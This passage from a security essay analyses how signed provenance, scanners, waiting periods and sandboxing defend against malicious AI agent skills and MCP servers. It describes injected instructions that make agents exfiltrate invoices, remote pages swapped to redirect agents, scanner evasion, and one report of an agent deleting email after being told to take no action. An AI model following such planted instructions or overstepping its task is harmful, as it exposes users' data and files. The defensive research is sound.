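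Under SLSA, source has integrity if it is what the producer intended and followed the producer's process. If the producer wants a skill to steal invoices, the same controls protect the sentence that tells it to, because nobody can remove that sentence before the skill reaches the user without breaking the signature. A stronger build platform doesn't help, because it still packages whatever the repository contains.

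### Four ways invoice-reader could be harmful

Example-org could put the sentence in version 1.0.0. Every check would pass, and a checker that uses trust on first use would record example-org/skills as the proper source for all later versions.

It could instead release clean versions up to 1.3.0 and add the sentence in 1.4.0. The new release would have the same repository, workflow and signer as the earlier ones, so the clean releases help the attack. The attackers whom Zenity Labs caught cloning skills did this on skills.sh, the software company Vercel's registry. They first waited for the install counts to grow, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*.

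In the third case, an honest example-org sells invoice-reader, and the buyer adds the sentence. This happened to a business that made more than 30 plugins for WordPress, the website software. Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* traces the sale to early 2025 on Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses. The buyer's first commit, on 8 August, added a backdoor, but the changelog listed only a compatibility check. The backdoor did nothing for eight months, then in April 2026 began putting spam, visible only to Google's crawler, into the sites. The plugins had a combined 400,000 installations, according to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026).

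Flippa had published a case study about the sale in July 2025, but WordPress.org does not tell users when a plugin changes owners. The buyer committed from a new account, so a tool that compared the accounts behind each release could have raised an alert. A buyer who takes over example-org's GitHub account along with the skill would not trigger that alert, because the account's name and permanent number would stay the same.

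In the last case, nobody changes invoice-reader. Following SKILL.md, the agent reads the current list of supplier formats from a web page, and one day that page includes an instruction to send the invoices elsewhere. AIR, a security firm, tested this method in June 2026 with a harmless payload. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how the firm got a skill into popular marketplaces, advertised it, and then replaced the content behind its link. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill had passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. AIR sells security products, so its count deserves some caution, but the method plainly works. A signature issued after those scans would have stayed valid after the swap.

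The publisher may be innocent in this last case, because an attacker could have taken over the web page. Example-org can avoid the problem by keeping the list in the skill's directory, where the digest covers it.

| Check | Harmful from the start | Harmful after clean releases | Sold to a new owner | Remote page turns harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest, signature and provenance | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
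| Comparison with earlier releases | Nothing to compare | Pass | Pass, if the buyer takes over the old accounts | Pass |
| Independent rebuild | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Evidence of two-person review | Pass, unless an honest reviewer objects | Pass, unless an honest reviewer objects | Pass, unless an honest reviewer objects | Pass |
| Could a reader find the harm in the files? | Yes | Yes, in 1.4.0 | Yes, in the buyer's release | No, only the link |

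Two-person review does little against a dishonest producer, who can open a second account and approve their own changes. SLSA makes the producer responsible for ensuring that nobody controls two reviewing accounts, but the producer is the party the user has reason to doubt.

### postmark-mcp

In September 2025 Koi, a security company, reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub repository and published it under the same name. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at the developer's domain, giftshop.club. Each email still went out normally, so an agent using the server had no reason to notice.

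Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had not previously published its server on npm. If a user had required provenance from Postmark's repository, their checker would have rejected every version of the package, including the 15 harmless ones, whether the developer supplied no provenance or accurate provenance for his own repository. The user would first have had to learn which repository was Postmark's, and anyone who looked that up could also have seen that Postmark's documentation listed no npm package. The main benefit of requiring provenance is therefore that software can repeat the check at each update.

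Provenance could not have distinguished 1.0.16 from 1.0.15. Both came from the same developer, and if he had built both from his own repository with the same workflow, their provenance would have differed only in details such as the commit. It would not have warned someone who knew the package was unofficial and chose it because it had worked well for 15 versions. Koi's software flagged 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed.

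### The XZ backdoor

While the postmark-mcp developer borrowed a trusted name, the attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in most Linux systems, became a trusted maintainer. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs how this happened. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending useful improvements to the project. The next year another account complained about slow releases and pressured the maintainer, Lasse Collin, who replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan would probably have a bigger role. By December 2022 Jia Tan was merging changes alone.

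That status also helped the attacker outside the project. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source programs by feeding them unusual input. In 2023 Jia Tan submitted a change to stop it from testing a feature that the backdoor would later need. A bot confirmed that the change came from an XZ maintainer and labelled it ready to merge, and Google's reviewers soon approved it. The bot identified the sender correctly, but the change removed a test that might have helped expose the attack.

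In February 2024 Jia Tan added two files to the public repository that looked like damaged test data, and released version 5.6.0. The files contained most of the backdoor. The script that extracted it during the build was only in the release archives, which Jia Tan had built and signed by hand. On an affected server, whoever held a certain private key could run commands without logging in. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains how he found the backdoor about five weeks after the release. Remote logins on his test machines were using too much processor time, and a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

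The signatures on the backdoored xz archives were genuine. In *Should any conclusions be drawn from the xz backdoor?*, a thread on a Python forum, one participant argues that trusted publishing would have changed nothing, because everyone would have seen valid proof that the archive came from an active, trusted maintainer. Proof of identity would indeed not have helped, but build provenance would have helped somewhat. If Linux distributions had accepted only archives that a hosted platform built from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to commit the extraction script in public or find another way to run it. A committed script might still have gone unnoticed, since nobody had questioned the test files, but the repository would have contained more evidence of the attack.

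Developers of C programs often add generated files to a release archive by hand, so a mismatch between the archive and the repository was not suspicious in itself. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates directly from the repository.

On the day of Freund's report, Liguori (2024) warned against trusting even old archives from the project's website, because the attacker clearly had the signing key and could have replaced them. A public log of digests would have shown which archives existed before the attack.

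### Does signing make attackers accountable?

A publisher can't easily deny signing a release, and one with a business to protect would lose a lot by signing malware. If NVIDIA signed a skill that stole passwords, its customers would know that NVIDIA had signed it and could sue.

A signature identifies an account, which may be free to create. SLSA deliberately permits anonymous and pseudonymous identities, reasoning that an account's history matters more to open-source projects than its owner's legal name. Lins and colleagues also note that maintainers of privacy tools could face repression if they had to reveal who they were. But allowing anonymity means that accountability depends on the account's history, and an attacker can build up a history, buy an account that has one, or attack without one.

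Jia Tan spent more than two years building a trusted reputation. Attackers can also buy one, sometimes cheaply. According to Anchor Hosting, a buyer paid $15,000 in 2017 for a WordPress plugin with 200,000 installations, or 7.5 cents per installation, and filled it with spam. Many attackers on skill registries operate without an established reputation. In February 2026, publishing on ClawHub required only a GitHub account that was at least a week old. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools to developers, describes a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads that disappeared from the registry on 3 February. The attacker published a renamed copy the same day.

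Checking legal identities would make attacks harder. Debian's maintainers meet in person and inspect identity documents before they sign a new colleague's key, and Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could use the European Union's digital identity system in a similar way. They also note that attackers can get around such checks by stealing an identity, deceiving whoever issues it, or bribing its owner. Using a real name does not always deter attackers either. The postmark-mcp developer used his, with a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, and when Koi contacted him he deleted the package and did not reply.

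### Does provenance bring harm into public view?

Making attackers put harmful behaviour in public source code helps less with a skill than with compiled software, because users can already read a skill's instructions, and usually its scripts, in the copy they install. Any user could also read the line that stole emails in postmark-mcp. Provenance adds the history of the text, including when a sentence appeared and which account added it.

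Even when a skill has a correct signature, someone still has to inspect its contents. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) says the XZ attackers hid their backdoor in test files because a change to the C code would have been obvious. Test data is public but meaningless to a human reader.

How closely people watch a registry also matters. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* follows one attacker, using the name Karli, across two public registries in July 2026. People were closely watching only one of them, PyPI, where defenders spotted Karli's first malicious package in under two hours and the second within one hour. On the other registry, Karli's malicious skills came from an account with no public activity before 2 July, yet they were trending by 11 July and again later that month. Their displayed install count passed 1.7 million, though it counts downloads, not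 victims.

### How many skills are malicious?

The best-documented early count comes from Snyk's ToxicSkills audit. Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh as of 5 February 2026, using a tool that combines fixed rules with several AI models. Its eight policies covered problems such as hidden instructions, malicious code, suspicious downloads and exposed passwords. People then reviewed hundreds of the skills.

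| Finding | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flaw of any severity | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| At least one critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
| Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |

Snyk's headline wrongly calls the 1,467 skills "malicious payloads". Most had weaknesses instead, such as a password left in the text or a step that reads untrusted web pages. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) also distinguishes the author's intent from how much damage a skill could do.

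The count of 76 malicious skills may be too low, since reviewers could easily miss one that the scanner had not flagged. Snyk also counted a skill again each time somebody republished it under another name, and one account was responsible for more than 40 skills with an identical pattern, so 76 is not the number of attackers.

Snyk also found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, fetched outside content and acted on it. That implies there were roughly 100 skills not confirmed as malicious whose behaviour somebody could change without editing the skill itself.

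Other counts from early 2026 are higher. Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%, and by 16 February had found 824 among more than 10,700, or just under 8%. The security company Bitdefender found about 17% among the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research group of another security company, Palo Alto Networks. The companies sampled at different times and used different tests, so 2% is best treated as a cautious round number.

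### What a signature does to the odds

Whether a signature should reassure anyone depends on how often malicious skills carry one compared with harmless skills. Bayes' rule gives the share of signed skills that are malicious:

```
P(malicious | signed) = M × s / (M × s + H × t)

M = share of skills that are malicious
H = share of skills that are harmless
s = share of malicious skills that carry a signature
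t = share of harmless skills that carry a signature
```

Suppose 200 of 10,000 skills are malicious. The figures in this example are illustrative, and only the 2% malicious share resembles a measurement. If anyone can sign and 30% of both malicious and harmless skills are signed, there are 60 malicious signed skills and 2,940 harmless ones. Now suppose somebody vets publishers before they can sign, and only 3% of malicious skills get through.

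| | Anyone can sign | Vetting before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills with a signature | 60 | 6 |
| Harmless skills with a signature | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| Malicious share of signed skills | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Malicious share of unsigned skills | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A correct signature leaves the risk at 2% if nobody has vetted the skill or its publisher. If somebody has, the risk falls to about a tenth of that, entirely because of the vetting. The signature lets the user confirm that this is the skill, or the publisher, that was vetted. The lack of a signature makes a skill hardly more suspicious, because most harmless skills are unsigned too.

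The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If vetting is tedious enough that half of the honest signers give up, the malicious share of signed skills doubles to 0.4%. If 12% of all skills are malicious, as in Koi's first count, 1.3% of signed skills are malicious even with vetting. If there is no vetting and attackers sign more often than honest publishers do, say 60% of the time, then 3.9% of signed skills are malicious, and a signature is weak evidence that a skill is malicious.

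The 3% figure is optimistic for three of the four cases. A vetter who examines example-org once, while invoice-reader is clean, will approve it. The signature will then keep its good reputation even if the publisher turns malicious, a sale takes place or the remote page changes, so vetting has to continue after the first release.

### What a signature still gives

Users can compare digests to confirm that they all have the same bytes. Example-org could sign two different archives and call both 1.4.0, a clean one for reviewers and a malicious one for a single customer. The digests would differ, so the customer could detect this by comparing digests with a reviewer, and a public log would hold an entry for each archive. This works only if software computes the digest, which the coding agents in Trent's account failed to do. It also doesn't cover remote content, since a web page can show each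 visitor something different.

Signatures also let researchers attribute a skill, at least to an account. Once they know that one skill is malicious, they can search any registry for everything else signed under the same identity. Such evidence already matters on ClawHub, where Koc and colleagues found that 24.3% of malicious verdicts had no scanner support and rested on provenance, metadata and moderation records.

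Signatures can make recall faster and more exact. Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove installed copies. After postmark-mcp disappeared from npm, installed copies kept forwarding email, and TechRadar reported that users had to delete the malicious skills by hand after the skills.sh campaign. The revocation check that OWASP recommends would stop agents from loading these copies, but only if someone revokes them. In the signing scheme from Pico's *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One*, the publisher issues the revocation. A malicious publisher has no reason to do this, so a registry or another third party also needs the power to revoke.

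Recalling a malicious plugin does not undo the damage it has already done. WordPress.org closed the sold plugins on 7 April 2026 and forced an update onto every affected site the next day, but the update did not remove the spam code that the backdoor had already written into another file.

Digests also help establish who was affected. Koi had to estimate the number of postmark-mcp's victims. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, and arrived at about 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 stolen emails a day. A company that records the digest of every skill on its machines can search for the malicious one and list exactly which machines had it. Such records are useful even without signatures. Anchor Hosting kept copies of its customers' sites, so it could find the affected plugins on 22 of them, identify the release that introduced the backdoor, and narrow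 the attack on one site to a period of less than seven hours.

If the harm came from a remote page, a company can use the digest to find everyone who had the skill, but not who received the malicious instructions. To find that out, it needs a record of what its agents fetched and when.

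## Which other checks cover what attestation leaves open?

An attestation can show where a file came from, but the file can still be harmful. Scanners and reviewers can examine what a skill does, a waiting period before installation gives other people time to find the harm, and limits at run time reduce the damage if everyone misses it. Most of these controls work better alongside attestations. For example, a scan report is of little use unless users can match it to the exact files they install.

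### Scan first, sign last

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* puts signing at the end of the release process. A product team first runs SkillEvaluator on the finished skill. Its first stage includes SkillSpector, a security scanner that checks for hidden instructions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. The second stage checks for duplicates in the catalogue. In the third, agents attempt the same tasks with and without the skill, because a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent's work worse. The team fixes serious findings or records why it accepts them, completes the skill card and then signs the directory.

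Suppose example-org signed invoice-reader before scanning it, and the scanner then found the sentence about the validation service. Deleting the sentence would change SKILL.md, so example-org would have to sign again. The first signature would still be valid for the harmful version, and anyone who had kept a copy could pass it off as a verified skill. Signing last avoids this. The signature then also covers the skill card, so nobody can later edit the list of known risks unnoticed.

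NVIDIA's *Release Checklist* tells teams to sign the exact directory that passed review. The signature covers evals/, which holds the test tasks, and node_modules/, which holds installed packages, but the required scan skips both. A company that relies on these signatures should therefore run SkillSpector separately on the whole directory, which NVIDIA describes as a broader scan. It should also read the scan report, since the team may have signed a skill with findings it had decided to accept.

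People still have to judge what the scanner reports. NVIDIA expects reviewers to know whether a skill's description matches what its executable files do and whether its permissions go beyond what it needs. A reviewer of invoice-reader could ask why a skill that fills in a local ledger has to contact a server.

### How far scanners agree

Koc and colleagues took the latest public versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills on 31 May 2026 and compared the results of the registry's three scanners. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious.

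| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Skills flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus and reputation services | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as dangerous commands | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities | 32,856 | 48.7% |

Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for each pair.

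Some of this disagreement was unavoidable because SkillSpector flagged six times as many skills as VirusTotal. Their overlap could not have exceeded 16% even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal did. VirusTotal and the static analyser are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, but they agreed on only 586 of 9,073.

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners specialise. The data support this for merely suspicious skills, 56.3% of which were flagged only by SkillSpector. The figures for the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious do not show it, because 192 of them had no SkillSpector result. SkillSpector flagged all of the other 14, or 6.8% of the total, while VirusTotal flagged 72.8%.

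The dataset measures agreement but cannot show which scanner is right, because a language model produced the registry's verdicts. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which ones raised a concern that a person should look into. The best scanner, which uses a language model, found 61% of these, while VirusTotal found 25% and static analysis 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates describe a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, and a skill that raised a concern was not necessarily malicious.

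### How often scanners are right

Two studies tested scanners on skills already labelled malicious or harmless. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. It also presented a system that combines pattern matching, a trial run in a sandbox and a language model's assessment. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged 13 public collections and tested three scanners on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills.

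| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default settings | 91% | 55% | Truong-Le and colleagues |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, serious findings only | 2.5% | 1.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Combined system | 85% | 8% | Truong-Le and colleagues |

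The two results for Cisco's scanner show how much depends on the test. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main instructions and counted only findings that it rated high or critical. They also turned off the part of SkillSpector that interprets prose, so their result is a poor guide to how well it works as NVIDIA uses it. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on Bhardwaj's own test set but flagged half of the harmless skills in Wang and colleagues' test, which is a good reason to distrust developers' results on their own data.

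The trial run was the most useful addition to the combined system. It can record a skill trying to read credentials or contact a server, which is stronger evidence than a suspicious line of text. But Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a clean run does not show that a skill is harmless, because the agent may never reach the harmful step.

False alarms matter because most skills are harmless. If 200 of 10,000 skills are malicious, a scanner with the combined system's error rates would flag 170 of them and miss 30, while also flagging about 820 harmless ones. The malicious share among skills that pass would fall from 2% to about 0.3%, but more than four in five alarms would be false, so people may stop reading them. Cisco's default settings would flag about 5,400 harmless skills. These estimates are rough because the false alarm rates come from only 60 skills.

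Researchers have also got malicious skills past current scanners, according to several studies that Wang and colleagues cite.

### A policy for invoice-reader

A scan or a review can itself be an attestation. The scanning service signs a statement with the archive's digest as its subject and the result as its predicate. SLSA's developers recommend using a policy to combine such statements with provenance. The company whose finance staff use invoice-reader might require the following:

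```
1. Build provenance
   signer     a workflow in example-org/skills
   subject    digest of the archive
   values     as in the expectations for invoice-reader

2. Review record
   signer     the platform that hosts example-org/skills
   subject    the commit named in the provenance
   property   ORG_SOURCE_TWO_PERSON_REVIEW

3. Scan result
   signer     the company's own scanning service
   subject    digest of the archive
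   result     no high or critical findings
   age        at most 7 days

Reject if anything is missing or any trusted scan failed.
```

The second requirement uses one of example-org's own properties, because SLSA has no summary value for Source Level 4.

The subjects link the three records. The scan and the provenance cover the same archive, and the provenance names the commit that the review record must cover. Without these links, example-org could present a clean scan of version 1.3.0 together with the provenance of 1.4.0.

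*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) gives similar conditions for when evidence should count. The evidence must concern the exact artifact, still be current, and come from a source entitled to make that kind of claim. The company's policy would therefore ignore a scan result that example-org signed itself. Koch also rejects a claim if any evidence contradicts it, whereas GitHub's command needs only one good provenance attestation. Koch's rule is better for scans, since otherwise a publisher could resubmit a skill until one scan passed. But the company needs to get the results directly from the scanning service, because a publisher would leave out the failures.

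A signed scan result from a trustworthy scanning service proves that the scan ran, but not that its verdict was right. The scanner could miss the sentence about the validation service, and the scanning service would then sign a pass with a valid signature. If example-org itself wrote the sentence, the provenance is still accurate, and two accounts that example-org controls can supply the review record. Only the scan can then reject the skill, so the policy is no stronger than the scanner against a malicious publisher.

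Under the seven-day limit, the company must rescan the same files as the scanner improves. The result should also record the scanner's version and settings, because they greatly affected the tests of Cisco's scanner.

The security team can summarise all three records in a VSA, but the laptops that rely on it cannot check how old the scan was. If the team checks a six-day-old scan and the laptops accept the VSA for another week, the scan may be 13 days old when somebody installs the skill. The laptops should therefore stop accepting the VSA when the scan expires.

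### Waiting and pinning

Defenders often find malicious releases of popular packages quickly. The 41 releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day before installing a new release would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time.

Several installers, including npm, pnpm and uv, offer a waiting period before they install a new release. Since version 11, pnpm waits one day by default, but it installs a newer release anyway if no older one fits. Users who want a strict limit have to set the period themselves. Dependabot gained a similar setting in July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories with Dependabot had adopted the setting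 by the end of April 2026, and that most of them chose seven days.

Waiting helps only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. A week would not have been long enough to catch the backdoors in XZ and the WordPress plugins, which both went unnoticed for more than a month. Waiting may also help less with skills than with popular packages, because fewer people examine skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment.

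A checker also needs a reliable start date for the waiting period. A skill copied from GitHub has no registry date, and whoever creates a git commit can choose its date. If the period starts at signing, an attacker could sign a release and hold it back until the period had passed. It is safer to count from the day the checker, or a monitor it trusts, first recorded the digest.

Pinning a skill by digest keeps the agent using the same files until the user chooses others. OWASP recommends this over pinning a version number, which somebody could reuse for different files. Pinning matters particularly for OpenClaw, which can load a changed skill without restarting, so a malicious update takes effect immediately. The agent's software should compare the digest each time it loads the skill. The user then needs to check the provenance, scan and waiting period only when changing the pin, although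 revocation checks should continue between changes. Pinning does not protect against a skill that was malicious from the start or one that follows instructions from a web page.

Both methods delay security fixes, but many projects already take much longer than any waiting period to install them. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined how quickly projects that use Maven adopted security releases of their dependencies. Even with Dependabot's security updates turned on, 63.8% of adoptions came more than 30 days late. Another week makes little difference to such projects, but it leaves a company that normally installs fixes on the first day with a known flaw for seven more days. OWASP cites a count of 12,812 OpenClaw installations that attackers could have taken over while users were slow to update.

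A policy can let security fixes skip the wait, but OWASP warns that an attacker can make a malicious release look like a patch. A sensible rule is to skip the wait only if an advisory from someone other than the publisher names that exact version. The other checks should still apply.

### Limits at run time

Limits at run time work whoever signed the skill. Under the principle of least privilege, a skill gets only the access that its task requires. For invoice-reader, that might be:

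```
read       the invoice folder
write      the ledger file
run        scripts/extract_totals.py
network    none
email      none
```

Suppose a skill's signature and provenance are valid, but its SKILL.md contains an instruction to send the invoices to the validation service, and every scanner misses it. The agent may try to comply, but the sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in, blocks the connection, and the invoices stay on the machine.

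Several designs apply this idea to skills. *SkillGuard* (2026) adapts Android's permissions, so that a skill declares what it needs and the system checks its permissions each time an agent invokes it. Bhardwaj proposes a sandbox that blocks everything outside the declared list. However, the publisher writes that list, and a malicious publisher can ask for too much. Attestations help because the archive's digest covers the list. If version 1.4.0 of invoice-reader requests network access for the first time, the installer can show the user the change, and example-org cannot deny making it.

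*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats every skill as untrusted by default. Even a signed skill stays "unverified" until a human operator acts. This is the right default, since a signature doesn't establish what the skill should be allowed to do.

Current products are less strict. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Claude Code can isolate files and network access, but users have to turn this on. Where an agent has neither permission prompts nor a list of permitted tools, a skill runs with all the user's privileges. OWASP reports that most OpenClaw users never set up its sandbox, and recommends isolation by default, with network access limited to named domains.

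A sandbox must restrict the agent's own tools as well as the skill's scripts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, points out that prose instructions act on the text the model is reading, where no firm boundary separates safe instructions from harmful ones. If extract_totals.py runs in a container but the agent outside can still send email, an instruction in SKILL.md could lead the agent to email the invoices. The restrictions must also account for other skills in the same session. If a second skill has permission to send email and both share one sandbox, the agent can read the invoices under the first skill's permission and send them under the second's.

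### When the skill needs the permission

Least privilege cannot prevent harm that uses a permission the skill needs. The postmark-mcp server needed permission to send email, and it used the same permission to send blind copies. A sandbox that let it contact only Postmark's servers would have let the copies through.

Asking the user to approve each message might not have helped. The server added the blind copy after the agent called it, so a user approving the agent's request would have seen only the intended recipient. A filter on the finished message could have blocked unknown recipients, but it would also have blocked the first email to any new customer.

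Scanners also have difficulty distinguishing data theft from legitimate data transfers. SkillSpector's warnings about data exfiltration were slightly more common among skills that ClawHub judged clean (1,196) than among those it judged suspicious (996). Koc and colleagues explain that an email summariser, for example, legitimately sends private text to a channel the user has chosen.

Narrower permissions can still reduce the damage. OWASP describes how Summer Yue of Meta AI asked OpenClaw to review an inbox without taking any action, but the agent deleted large amounts of email. No attacker was involved. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions and still allowed the review.

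### The three attackers against the controls

The table assumes that somebody actually performs each check and that the user's expectations are correct.

| Control | Outsider | Hijacked pipeline | Malicious publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest, signature and provenance | Stop altered copies and imitations | Usually pass | Pass |
| Record of two-party review | Adds little to provenance | Stops a lone attacker who has to change the source | Passes if the publisher controls two accounts |
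| Scan and review of the contents | May find the harm | May find the harm | May find the harm |
| Waiting period | Helps if somebody reports the imitation | Helps where many people watch, as with TanStack | Helps little if the harm is well hidden or starts later |
| Pinning by digest | Stops later substitutions | Keeps a new malicious release out until the user updates | Keeps out later changes, except to content the skill fetches |
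| Limits at run time | Block actions outside the skill's permissions | Block actions outside the skill's permissions | Block actions outside the skill's permissions |
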